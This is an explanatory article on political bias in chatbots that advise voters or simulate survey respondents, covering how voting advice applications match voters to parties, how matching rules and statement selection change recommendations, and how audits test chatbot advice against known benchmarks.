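# Bias in language models that advise voters or simulate them

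## What voting advice tools and simulated voters do

A voting advice application, such as StemWijzer or Kieskompas in the Netherlands, is a website that compares a user's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates and ranks them by a fixed, usually published, rule. Some voters now ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT which party or candidate suits them. Chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Researchers, pollsters and campaigns have also begun to use language models to answer surveys in place of voters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers discussed both uses at a meeting at Georgetown University days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In both, the model turns a description of a person into a political choice, and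 it can err in a consistent direction.

Ria, a hypothetical voter, is a 46-year-old nurse who wants higher taxes on large fortunes and faster cuts in carbon emissions. She also wants stricter limits on asylum and longer prison sentences. An adviser has to say which party fits her. The right answer depends on congruence, meaning how closely a voter's policy views agree with a party's positions, and not on how other nurses vote.

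A simulator predicts how people like Ria would answer a survey question or vote. The researcher writes a persona, which describes a person's age, sex, party and views, and tells the model to answer as that person. The set of answers is called a simulated respondent, and researchers call the practice silicon sampling. The right answer is whatever real people of that description do, including those who vote against their own policy views out of habit or because they like a leader.

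The same output can therefore be right for one task and wrong for the other. Suppose that one party agrees with Ria more than any other does, and that of 100 real people who match her description, 60 vote for that party and 40 for a rival. An adviser that names the first party every time is right, but a simulator that does so leaves out the 40 people who vote for the rival. A simulator should reproduce the answer distribution, which is the share of respondents who choose each option of a question.

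In practice, voters often give an adviser only a loose description of their views. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes an hours-long conversation that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, had with ChatGPT about his ballot. Johnson usually votes Republican, switches to a Democrat or a third party when the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and calls himself left on immigration. A voter in Los Angeles gave Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, even less information. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a reprinted New York Times report, she sent a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined, and gave advice only after she asked for progressive groups' guides and for strategic options. A voting advice application would have shown both voters the same fixed list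 of statements.

Simulation is less visible to the public than voting advice. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists synthetic AI surveys and fake respondents among the year's difficulties. The two are easy to confuse, but fake respondents enter surveys of real people without the pollster's knowledge, while researchers create simulated respondents on purpose.

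### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software draws one. The probabilities come from training. Developers first have the model predict the next token across a very large amount of text, which leaves it with many associations, for instance between nurses, trade unions and left-wing parties. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This later training shapes the chatbot's tone and what it declines to do, such as pick a candidate.

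A model has no record of a party programme published after its training ended, so it needs web search to find one. Anchor Change's newsletter issue *Voters are using AI to fact-check* describes how the model searches for relevant facts, adds what it finds to the text it is working from, and bases its answer on that. The answer then depends on which pages the search returns. Anchor Change points out that several large news organisations block AI companies from collecting their pages, which by itself changes what a chatbot can find about a candidate.

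Repeated runs differ mostly because the model picks each token at random, weighted by probability. If, when it names a party, it gives party A a probability of 0.6, party B 0.3 and party C 0.1, then on average six out of ten people who type the same question will get A. Each pick also affects the tokens that follow. Answers can also differ because search results change and because some chatbots use a memory of the user's past conversations. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton study of 160 users' own accounts. The researchers therefore sent every question four times per account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. They measured how much answers varied within the same setting, and only a larger difference between the two settings could count as an effect of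 memory.

### Random error, bias, and three meanings of political bias

Random error changes from run to run and cancels out over many runs, but systematic bias remains. Suppose the benchmark for Ria, the answer a test treats as correct, is party C, and a chatbot names C in only 40 of 100 runs. If the other 60 runs are split evenly among six other parties, C is still the most frequent answer, and a designer can fix the tool by running it many times and taking that answer. If all 60 name party A, the most frequent answer is wrong, and more runs won't correct it.

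For answers on a numerical scale, the estimate of bias is the average answer minus the benchmark. The uncertainty from random error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent runs, so four times as many runs halve it. More runs don't help a voter who asks only once, because random error in that single answer can send her to the wrong party just as bias can.

An adviser can also be biased without favoring the left or the right overall. If it sends half of all moderate voters to a left-wing party and half to a right-wing one, its average left-right error is about zero, but it never recommends the party in between.

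People who call a model politically biased may mean its own answers to political questions, its advice to voters, or its simulations of voters. To test a model's own answers, testers ask questions such as whether the state should tax large fortunes more heavily, without describing a voter, and look for a political lean. These questions have no agreed correct answer, so testers tend to look for even treatment instead. Anthropic, according to Anchor Change, runs its models on thousands of paired prompts that take opposing political positions. To test advice, testers describe a voter and check the recommended party against a benchmark such as the parties' own stated positions. To test simulated voters, they compare them with a real survey.

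A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that answers every opinion question with a fair account of the arguments may still, when asked to match voters to parties, name only the few parties that appear most often in its training text. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports a similar result from the Netherlands, where the data protection regulator found that chatbots put one of the same two parties, one on the right and one on the left, first in more than 56% of cases.

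A model given every party's programme and a sound matching formula may offer accurate advice but still simulate voters poorly. For example, if 70% of conservative voters in a real survey oppose a wealth tax but all 100 simulated conservatives oppose it, each simulated answer is believable but the distribution is wrong. Conversely, a model whose own answers lean left may imitate a conservative persona well, because the persona gives it different text to continue from.

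Even among tests of voting advice, the result depends on what the tester counts. The Algorithms+Elections Project found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to voting-advice questions, so a test that looked only for endorsements would find almost no bias in ChatGPT. Yet across all the questions, turning memory on moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary. Because the shift runs in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, testers can miss it if they average the results over a balanced group of users.

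### Centrist parties, moderate voters and mixed views

Complaints that chatbots neglect "the centre" can refer to quite different failures, involving centrist parties, moderate voters, mixed-view voters or qualified views. A centrist party is near the middle of its country's party system. A moderate voter takes middle positions on most issues. A mixed-view voter, such as Ria, has firm views, some typical of the left and some of the right, which may average out to the middle. A qualified view is a position on a single issue, held with conditions or reservations that a yes-or-no answer cannot express. Any kind of voter can have one.

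In the table, 1 is the typical answer of the left, 5 the typical answer of the right, and 3 the middle.

| | Wealth tax | Asylum | Climate | Prison sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate voter | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixed-view voter (Ria) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Voter with a qualified view | 2 | "Stricter limits, but not for families with children" | 2 | 1 | unclear |
| Centrist party | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

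The example can also include a left-wing party that answers 1 on every issue and a right-wing party that answers 5. A simple matching rule, one of several, adds up the differences between a voter's answers and a party's. By this rule, the moderate voter is 2 points from the centrist party and 8 from each of the others, while Ria is 8 points from all three. Her average of 3 makes her look like a natural supporter of the centrist party, but her actual answers don't support that. A party that matched her views would be left-wing on wealth and climate and strict on asylum and crime, and many countries have no such party.

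The third voter's problem is that a form with five buttons forces her to choose 3, 4 or 5 on asylum, and choosing 3 makes her look like a moderate on that issue. She can explain her condition about the families to a chatbot in her own words, but a tester has to check whether it affects the recommendation.

These distinctions determine what a piece of evidence can prove. If chatbots seldom recommend centrist parties, moderate voters get worse advice, but Ria's advice may be no worse. A simulated electorate may have the correct number of people whose answers average 3, yet all of them may be moderates, with nobody like Ria. This error is visible only in their answers on individual issues.

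### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Estimates for the United States in 2026 range from 8% to 40% of adults. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October, in which 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections. A local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), puts the share at 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of the 8% who used chatbots this way, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. The second use, reported by roughly 3% of all adults, is closer to the adviser's task.

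The 40% comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project quotes it beside Pew's figure and attributes the range to how pollsters ask the question. A third survey supports that explanation. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which implies that about 44% do. Verasight asked about "politics", which covers far more than one election. It also worded the question as if respondents already used chatbots, asking for their reasons "when using AI chatbots" and offering "never" as one of the options.

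That 44% is probably too high. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that about half of US adults use chatbots and 13% get news from them. For Verasight's figure to be right, about nine in ten chatbot users would have to consult them about politics. For the 40% to be right, if it covered chatbots alone, about four in five would have to.

Asking about past use as well as current use seems to matter less. Anchor Change reports that in a Rainey Center poll from spring 2026, only 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter, nearly the same as Pew's figure for current use. The choice of denominator matters more, since Pew's 8% of adults is 15% of chatbot users. NPR wrote that about 42% of chatbot users search for information with them, but Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026),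 the full results of the February survey, gives 42% as the share of all adults and 86% as the share of users.

Other polls measure intentions. In May 2026, 15% of US registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* Before the October 2025 election in the Netherlands, AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, asked 1,220 members of the standing LISS survey panel how likely they were to ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17.2% said they were likely to, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those 55 and over. Some of them will not have done so, and other respondents, as AlgoSoc notes, may have concealed a habit they thought others would disapprove of.

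All these figures leave out some people who read a model's text without going to a chatbot. A voter who searches for a candidate's name and reads the AI summary at the top of the results may well sincerely tell a pollster that she has never asked an AI about politics. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes, but that figure covers searches on any subject, so it doesn't measure election use.

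## Matching a voter to a party by formula

The designers of a voting advice application choose policy statements and record where each party stands on them. Users respond to the same statements and can often mark some as more important. The software then computes how well each user matches each party and shows the result. The designers' choices at every step can move a party up or down the ranking.

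StemWijzer, the most popular voting advice application in the Netherlands, began as a paper test in 1989 and now has about thirty statements, according to ProDemos' *VoteMatch*. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is a licensed version of it. Switzerland's Smartvote matches users with individual candidates and lets them build a list of candidates from several parties. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) counts over 9 million StemWijzer users in 2023 and about 26 million uses of Wahl-O-Mat in the German federal election of 2025. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, 2021) pooled 22 studies and linked using the tools to changes in vote choice, with an odds ratio of 1.44 (1 would mean no link) and large differences between studies.

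### Choosing the statements

A statement helps a party when many users share the party's position on it and rival parties do not. A list of statements mostly about pensions and hospitals therefore helps different parties than a list mostly about asylum and crime, even if every statement is fair. Wording also affects users' answers. People are more willing to disagree that something "should be forbidden" than to agree that it "should be allowed", although both answers express the same view.

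Designers usually want statements that are politically important, cover many issues and divide the parties. In some countries the parties can veto a statement or negotiate its wording. But Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) point out in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* that designers don't systematically check how their choice of statements will spread the advice over the parties. The researchers measured this effect using 50 possible statements for Doe De Stemtest, a Flemish application. Political scientists from four universities had written the statements, balancing them by issue and direction, and the parties had answered all of them. In April 2007 a polling firm put the same 50 to a random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians.

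The finished application had room for 36 statements, and there are about 937 billion ways to pick 36 from 50. The researchers drew 500,000 of these selections at random. For each selection, they found the party closest to each respondent and calculated the share of respondents matched to each party. The respondents' answers and the parties' positions stayed the same, so only the selection could change the result.

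| Party or alliance | Average share of advice | Standard deviation | Share of the 2007 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP.A-Spirit (socialists) | 39.2% | 7.2 | 16.3% |
| CD&V-N-VA (Christian democrats) | 16.0% | 4.1 | 29.6% |
| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 12.5% | 3.6 | 19.0% |
| VLD-Vivant (liberals) | 6.8% | 3.9 | 18.8% |
| Groen! (greens) | 3.8% | 2.5 | 6.3% |

The Christian democrats were the best match for 5% of respondents under one selection of statements and for 32% under another. The liberals' share ran from 0.3% to 23%. These are the extremes of half a million draws. Going by the standard deviation, the Christian democrats' share was between 12% and 20% in about two-thirds of selections. But any two selections of 36 statements from the same 50 have at least 22 in common, so two teams that wrote their lists independently could easily differ by more.

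On average, the socialists came first for 39% of respondents, but they won only 16% of the vote. Perhaps the 50 statements favoured them, or many Flemish voters agreed with them on policy but voted for another party out of habit or because of its leader. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it varied only which statements were selected from one list.

Weighting the statements made the advice less stable. In a second round of simulations, Walgrave and colleagues gave a statement more weight for a party whose manifesto devoted more space to the issue. The average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 percentage points, and the liberals' more than doubled, to 8.4. A party with a few heavily weighted issues gains or loses a lot depending on whether the list of statements covers them.

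Real applications differ at least as much. StemWijzer recommended the Dutch Christian Democrats in 11% of its advice in 2002, barely 3% a year later and 15% in 2006, according to a comparison that Walgrave and colleagues cite. In 2006, only 43% of the people who used both StemWijzer and Kieskompas got identical advice. StemWijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of them, and Kieskompas to 12%. The selection of statements can't explain all of that gap, since the two tools also placed the parties and computed the match differently.

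In *A perfect match?*, Lefevere and Walgrave (2014) asked whether the Belgian application matches voters with the parties that "should be" close to them. Its advice resembled their benchmark, which was the party nearest to the voter on a single left-right line. This is reassuring for voters whose opinions fit that line, but the benchmark is wrong for a voter with mixed views, such as Ria, because it puts her in the middle.

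### Placing the parties

Designers can ask the parties for their positions, have experts derive them from programmes and speeches, or do both. At Kieskompas, experts code the documents, the parties place themselves, and the final position draws on both. Parties that place themselves can answer strategically, as Gatti (2026) notes in *Measuring Issue Congruence in Western Europe*, while experts make most of their mistakes on parties that are new, small or out of government.

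One strategy for a party is to answer "neutral". On a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), a party at 0 is never more than 2 points from any user, while a party at +2 can be 4 points away. If users are spread evenly over the five answers, their average distance is 1.2 points from the neutral party and 2 points from the party at +2. A party that mostly answers "neutral" therefore rarely comes last under a distance rule, and it does well among users whose answers follow no clear pattern.

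One way to check the placements is to compare them with other sources. *Matching voters to parties* (Wagner and Ruusuvirta, 2012) compares party positions from 13 applications in seven European countries with expert surveys and party manifestos. The positions agreed well on the general left-right scale and on the economy, but less well on immigration and the environment.

Gatti found a similar pattern in the congruence between parties and their voters. He studied 60 parties in 12 Western European countries in 2014. For each party and issue, he subtracted the voters' positions from the party's and averaged the differences. He calculated three versions of this measure. The first took both party and voter positions from euandi, a voting advice application for European Parliament elections. The other two took voter positions from the European Election Study, a post-election survey, and party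 positions from either an expert survey or coded manifestos. The table shows how strongly the euandi version correlates with the other two.

| Issue | With the expert version | With the manifesto version |
|---|---|---|
| European integration | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Redistribution | 0.56 | -0.09 |
| Gender issues | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Environment | 0.27 | 0.17 |

With all issues pooled, the correlation is 0.53 for experts and 0.26 for manifestos. The expert figure is respectable, given that the two versions had different voters and differently worded questions, but some of the agreement may come from a shared method, since experts also helped place the parties in euandi. The manifesto version does worse partly because coders infer a party's position from how much of the text falls into each category, which mixes up what the party wants with how much it writes about it.

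Euandi's users were younger, better educated and more often male than the electorate. Gatti weighted the data to correct for this, and the correlations hardly changed. The placement of the parties explained more than this skew did. The euandi and expert versions differed most for parties that were new to euandi and parties on which the experts disagreed with one another.

These correlations show how much a benchmark depends on its source, but they can't show which source is wrong, because none of the three is the truth. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested Gemini's advice with expert placements, which are a fairly good substitute for an application's own placements on European integration but a poor one on the environment. An average gap also hides individual mismatches, because voters to the left of their party cancel out voters to its right.

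### Computing the match

A voter and a party each answer the same statements on the scale from -2 to +2. The voter's answer to a statement is v and the party's is p. Five rules cover most of what designers use or researchers have proposed.

- **Exact agreement** counts the statements on which v and p are identical. The highest count wins.
- **City-block distance**, also called Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences |v − p|. The smallest total wins.
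- **Euclidean distance** squares each difference, adds the squares and takes the square root. The smallest result wins. One difference of 2 counts as much as four differences of 1.
- **The directional scalar product** multiplies v by p for each statement and adds up the products. The highest total wins. Two answers on the same side give a positive product, which grows with the strength of both, and answers on opposite sides give a negative one.
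- **A hybrid** averages a proximity score and a directional score. One version gives each statement a proximity score of 1 − |v − p|/2 and a directional score of vp/4. Both run from -1 to 1, so they can be averaged.

Suppose a voter answers (0, 0, 0, 2, 2), a moderate party answers (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and an extreme party answers (2, 2, 2, 2, 2).

| Rule | Moderate party | Extreme party | Recommended party |
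|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0 | 2 | Extreme |
| City-block distance | 5 | 6 | Moderate |
| Euclidean distance | 2.24 | 3.46 | Moderate |
| Scalar product | 4 | 8 | Extreme |
| Hybrid, equal parts | 1.75 | 2 | Extreme |

The moderate party is one point away from the voter on all five statements. The extreme party is two points away on three of them and agrees fully on the other two. The moderate party is therefore closer by city-block distance, at 5 against 6, but if the voter had also answered 2 on the third statement, the extreme party would have been closer, at 4 against 5. The moderate party has a clearer lead under Euclidean distance, which gives more weight to large differences. The hybrid picks the moderate party only if the proximity score gets more than two thirds of the weight.

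Under the scalar product, as long as the voter leans one way, a party gains by moving further out on the voter's side, even if it goes far past the voter's own position. A centrist party that answers 0 to every question scores 0 with every voter, so it can win only when every other party scores below zero. Defenders of the rule argue that many people know which side they are on without having an exact position in mind, and want a party that will push hard for that side. They add a limit beyond which a party becomes unacceptable, but there is no agreed way to set it. A variant of the rule uses only the direction of the answers and ignores their strength. It can't separate the two parties in the example, because the extreme party's answers are twice the moderate party's.

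The rules also give different results for Ria. On this scale her answers are (-2, 2, -2, 2), and the left-wing, centrist and right-wing parties from her earlier example answer -2, 0 and +2 throughout. City-block distance, which that example used, places her equally far from all three. Euclidean distance is 4 for the centrist party and 5.66 for each of the others, so it matches her with a party that shares none of her answers. Exact agreement produces a tie between the left and the right, and the scalar product is 0 for all three parties. A designer who chooses Euclidean distance because it seems more precise will steer voters with mixed views toward the centre.

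### Neutral answers, skipped statements and importance weights

A neutral answer affects the match differently under each rule. A distance rule treats it as a position halfway between the two sides, so a neutral party matches it perfectly. Under exact agreement, it matches only other neutral answers, so a party that leans slightly one way gets no more credit than one at either end. The scalar product multiplies the neutral answer, coded as zero, by the party's position, so the result is always zero, as if the statement had been removed. The hybrid keeps half of the distance rule's proximity effect if its two parts have equal weight.

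Software should normally leave out a statement on which the user has no opinion. Recording a 0 instead doesn't affect the scalar product, but the distance rules then count the missing opinion as a neutral position. In the example, if the voter's three zeros are neutral answers, the moderate party is closer to her, with a city-block distance of 5 against 6 for the extreme party. If they mean that she has no opinion and the software drops them, only the last two statements count, and the extreme party is closer, with a distance of 0 against 2. The same problem arises when a party has no known position. Software that leaves out the missing statement should also divide the distance by the number of statements that remain, or the party will look closer just because fewer differences are added up.

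Importance weights multiply a statement's contribution. If the voter in the example doubles the weight of the two statements she feels strongly about, the city-block distances become 7 for the moderate party and 6 for the extreme one. Weights and strong answers measure different things, since a person may strongly favour a smoking ban in cafés but not care much about it when she votes. But people may well give extra weight to the statements they hold firm views on, and then a weighted proximity rule produces some of the same results as a directional one.

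The number of answer options also affects the advice. Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, took answers on a 101-point scale from a tool for the 2014 Dutch local elections and converted them to shorter scales, and the same users got different advice. A short scale removes the information that separates a moderate party from an extreme one. StemWijzer offers agree, disagree and neither, plus the option to skip. On such a scale both parties in the example agree with everything, so no matching rule can distinguish them.

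### Studies that compare the rules

Most European applications use a form of proximity. Wagner and Ruusuvirta found this in the 13 they examined, along with some elements of directional voting and issue importance. City-block and Euclidean distance are the common choices, according to *It is Not Your Preferences That Count* by Vassil, Solvak and colleagues. EU&I (formerly euandi) uses city-block distance and converts it to a percentage of overlap, as its *Calculating the nearest political party* explains. In the worked example, that conversion would give the moderate party 75% and the extreme party 70%.

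A second decision is how many dimensions to use. The software can compare a voter and a party statement by statement, or first combine the statements into one or two broader scales, such as left-right and conservative-liberal, and measure the distance there. Combining statements reduces the effect of odd answers and allows the results to be drawn as a map, but it also hides differences within a scale. On a single left-right scale, Ria has exactly the same position as the centrist party. If wealth and climate form one scale and asylum and crime another, her position of (-2, 2) still shows her mixed views, but Euclidean distance still ranks the centrist party first.

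*The design effects of voting advice applications* (Louwerse and Rosema, 2014) is the broadest test of these decisions. It used real answers from StemWijzer users and recalculated their advice under other spatial models, meaning other combinations of dimensions and distance measures. Most users would have received different advice under another model, and how often each party came first also depended strongly on the model. The users, their answers and the parties' positions stayed the same, so these differences came from the calculation alone. In an earlier conference paper with the same main title, Louwerse and Rosema point out that even a tool that shows no map, like StemWijzer, has a spatial model built into its formula.

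The "most users" result is striking, but it covers only the top recommendation. A user whose first and second parties swap places gets different advice, though both parties may suit her about equally well. The change is far more serious for a user whose top recommendation moves from a party on the left to one on the right. Researchers who repeat this kind of test should report how far apart the old and new recommendations are, as well as how often they differ.

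Such a comparison also does not show which rule is best. One way to decide is to choose the rule that best predicts how people vote. Mendez (2012), in *Matching voters with political parties and candidates*, tested four algorithms on data from four experiments with voting advice applications, and the results raised several concerns about the design of future tools. In a separate paper, *Modelling Proximity Versus Directional Logic in VAAs*, he compared the predictions of proximity and directional rules across countries, both statement by statement and on combined scales. He also asked whether the rule voters seem to follow depends on the party system, for example on whether competition pulls parties toward the centre or away from it.

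Predicting how people vote is the right test for a simulator but a doubtful one for an adviser, because a formula also scores higher when it reproduces votes cast out of habit. Some experimental tools rely entirely on prediction and recommend whichever party users with similar answers intend to vote for.

The alternative is to choose a rule for its meaning. City-block distance suits a user who wants a party to do roughly what she would do on each issue, and the scalar product suits one who wants a party to push policy in her direction. Congruence has no exact value until someone picks a measure. When two reasonable measures give different answers for a voter, nothing in the data determines which party is closer, so a test that treats one answer as an error only checks whether the result follows a chosen convention.

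### A robustness test in Denmark

The Danish newspaper Politiken runs a Kandidattest, or candidate test, that compares users with individual candidates on 20 questions. For *It Takes So Little to Change So Much*, Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026) obtained the test's code and documentation through an information request and rebuilt the test to see how easily its advice changes.

Users answer each question from 1 to 5 and mark it as important, neutral or not important. Each point of difference between user and candidate adds 9, 6 or 3 points of distance, respectively. Each question also adds a fixed amount of 0 if important, 6 if neutral and 12 if not important. These fixed amounts are the same for every candidate, so before rounding, candidates are ranked by city-block distance with importance weights of 3, 2 and 1. The software divides the total distance by 720, the highest possible, converts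 the result to a percentage, rounds it up and subtracts it from 100.

The fixed amounts do change the percentage the user sees. A user who marks all 20 questions as not important sees a match of 66% with a candidate she agrees with completely and 33% with one she disagrees with completely. The percentage therefore depends partly on how many questions the user cares about, so two users can't compare theirs.

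For each change to the algorithm, the researchers generated 100,000 users with random answers and random importance marks and matched them with the 779 candidates in the 2022 general election data. They counted an outcome as changed if the set of top-ranked candidates differed, including when one candidate joined or left a tie.

Adding one point to the weight for exact agreement changed 23% to 27% of outcomes, depending on the importance level. Most of these changes were between candidates of the same party, and the recommended party changed in about 8% to 10% of cases. In the 2025 test for Copenhagen, where 16 parties each gave one set of answers, the extra point changed 16% to 18% of outcomes.

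Adding one point to every weight in the table changed the top candidates in 22% of cases and the party in 9%. Astante and colleagues take this as a sign of serious robustness problems, but the change adds exactly 20 points to every candidate's total, so it can't alter their order. The cause has to be the rounding. One percentage point covers 7.2 points of distance, so candidates with slightly different totals can share a percentage and appear tied. When all totals shift, the boundaries between percentages fall in different places, and different candidates appear tied. Rounding also explains the third test, in which raising all the weights for one importance level changed 18% of outcomes. Both effects would vanish if Politiken ranked candidates by their unrounded totals. Rounding probably accounts for part of the 23% to 27% as well.

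Removing a question had a larger effect, which rounding alone can't explain. When the researchers dropped one question that the user had marked as important, more than half of the candidate recommendations changed, as did 30.9% of the party recommendations. Averaged over the three importance levels, the recommended party changed in 21.6% of cases. This fits what Walgrave and colleagues found in Flanders, but dropping one question in twenty also removes real information, so a good rule should respond somewhat.

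The study's main weakness is its use of random users, as Astante and colleagues partly acknowledge. Real opinions are correlated. Someone who wants lower taxes, for example, is more likely than average to want less social spending. They write that this could make the advice more or less stable. More stable seems more likely, at least for voters with clear views, because a random user fits no party especially well, so the top scores lie close together and a small change can reorder them. Because of how neutral answers are scored, random users will also tend to match candidates who gave many middle answers, so the test provides little information about the other candidates.

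This uncertainty also affects the estimate of the political stakes. In a Danish election survey, 62% of voters had used a voting advice application in 2022, and about 45% of those said they had followed its advice, or roughly a million people. From this the researchers calculate that a one-point change in a single weight could affect between 13,000 and 98,000 votes, or up to five seats, and that dropping one question could affect about 217,000 votes, or 10 to 12 seats. The governing coalition had a three-seat margin. The vote and seat estimates are upper limits because they assume that every changed recommendation changes a vote and that all those votes move in the same direction, whereas in practice many would cancel out. They also assume that all Danish applications work like this one.

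### Showing the result, and whether a public rule protects the user

The display affects how much a small difference matters. The Kandidattest gave the picture and percentage of the top candidate almost half the page, so a candidate one point behind got little attention. Astante and colleagues found that longer lists are more stable. When they added three points to one of the weights for close answers, the new ranking's correlation with the original was only about 0.6 in the top three, 0.8 in the top six and almost 0.9 in the top fifteen. They recommend showing several candidates, explaining where each agrees and disagrees with the user, and using at least 25 questions.

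According to StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions*, a user whose top parties are close together can take an extra round of three or five statements on which those parties differ. The round can still end in a draw if the user keeps choosing an option that neither party took. This is more honest than ranking close parties by a decimal point, but it lets three or five statements decide between two parties that thirty could not separate.

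Defenders of these tools argue that people can check and criticise a published rule in a way they can't with a chatbot's reasoning. The studies in this section support that argument. The same answers always produce the same ranking, so researchers could change the statements or the distance measure, hold everything else constant and see exactly what changed. The rounding problem in Denmark can be found by doing the calculation by hand. A designer can then correct it, and a party that feels unfairly treated can point to the line in the formula it objects to.

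Atkinson and Saproza write that these applications nearly always make their method explicit. Yet the Danish researchers had to request information, and they thank Politiken for being one of the few media companies that answered. Besides the formula, an outsider needs the party positions, the statements that the designers rejected and the treatment of missing answers to repeat the calculation.

Even full publication does little to help the voter, who sees a party's name and a percentage but isn't told that another common rule would have put a different party first. A study that Garzia and colleagues summarise tracked Danish users and found that most concentrated on the party they already preferred, although many also explored others. This is a sensible way to use a ranking, but it doesn't show users how the ranking was calculated. A voter can read a statement she distrusts and skip it, but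 she can't choose between city-block and Euclidean distance, and may not know that anyone made that choice.

Designers could easily close much of this gap, because the software can run several rules on the same answers in a fraction of a second. If one party comes first under every rule, and still does when any single statement is left out, the user can rely on the match. If not, the page can list the parties that came first at least once and the statements that separate them. Ria would see the centrist party first under one rule and ties under the others, and the page could include a clear note that no party shares most of her views.

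## Testing a chatbot's voting advice against a known answer

A chatbot has no matching rule that an outsider can look up and recalculate, so testers have to judge it by its answers. In an audit, they describe voters whose best party they already know, ask the chatbot for advice, and compare its answer with the known one. Between October 2025 and November 2026, four teams published audits of advice for Dutch, Hungarian, Danish and German elections. All four found that chatbots favoured some parties over others, but they differed on which parties, partly because the teams used different methods to create the voter descriptions and to decide which party suited each voter best.

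### Designing an audit

The tester first chooses the voter profiles, which largely determine the benchmark. The simplest method is to copy a party's own answers to the statements of a voting advice application and present them as a voter's views, which makes that party the right answer. A tester can also copy the answers of individual candidates or use those of real people from a survey. Survey respondents have no predefined right answer, so the tester has to calculate one from a matching rule and a set of party positions. The rule and the positions then affect the result, as they do in a voting advice application.

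A tester who copies profiles from parties' answers should also compute the distance between every pair of parties beforehand, to know which mistakes are serious. If two parties gave the same answer to 28 of 30 statements, a chatbot that confuses them has made a small mistake.

The tester must next choose between the app and the API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts straight to the model. Voters use the app, which adds the company's hidden instructions and often web search and memory. The company can change any of these at any time. Through the API, a tester can name a model version, control the settings and send thousands of prompts. But the model runs without the app's instructions, and usually without search, so its answers may differ from those voters see. In both cases each prompt needs a new session, or one profile may affect the answer to the next.

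Because answers vary at random, the tester sends each prompt several times. Coders then sort the replies into categories. This is easy if the tester asks for a single party name, but doing so also suppresses the refusals and reservations that a real voter might get. Coders need written rules for free-text replies, because they can easily disagree about whether a reply is a recommendation if it opens with a refusal, describes four parties and calls one of them "closest". Refusals also need their own category, and a report should give the share of correct answers both among all replies and among recommendations only. If a chatbot refuses four times out of ten, names the right party three times and a wrong one three times, it is right in 30% of its replies but in 50% of its recommendations.

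The comparison works best as a table with a row for each right answer and a column for each party the chatbot named. In this invented example, the tester copied 100 profiles from each of three parties.

| Profiles copied from | Left-wing party named | Centrist party named | Right-wing party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing party | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Centrist party | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Right-wing party | 0 | 5 | 95 |

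The chatbot is right 210 times out of 300, or 70%, but it recommends the wrong party to four out of five centrist profiles. The column totals also show the problem, since the centrist party received 10% of the recommendations when it should have received a third. An audit that publishes only these totals can show that something is wrong, but not which voters got bad advice.

### What a fair share would be

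About a week before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority published a comparison of four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas. According to its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots ranked either the PVV, Geert Wilders' far-right Party for Freedom, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

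Whether 56% is too much depends on the profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, write that the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voting profiles for each party in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports a total of 1,500 fictitious voters, with the chatbots having to name the three best matches for each. Fifteen parties held seats, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025), so 200 profiles per party would make 3,000. The figures would fit together if the authority made 100 profiles per party for each of the two voting tools, but that is a guess.

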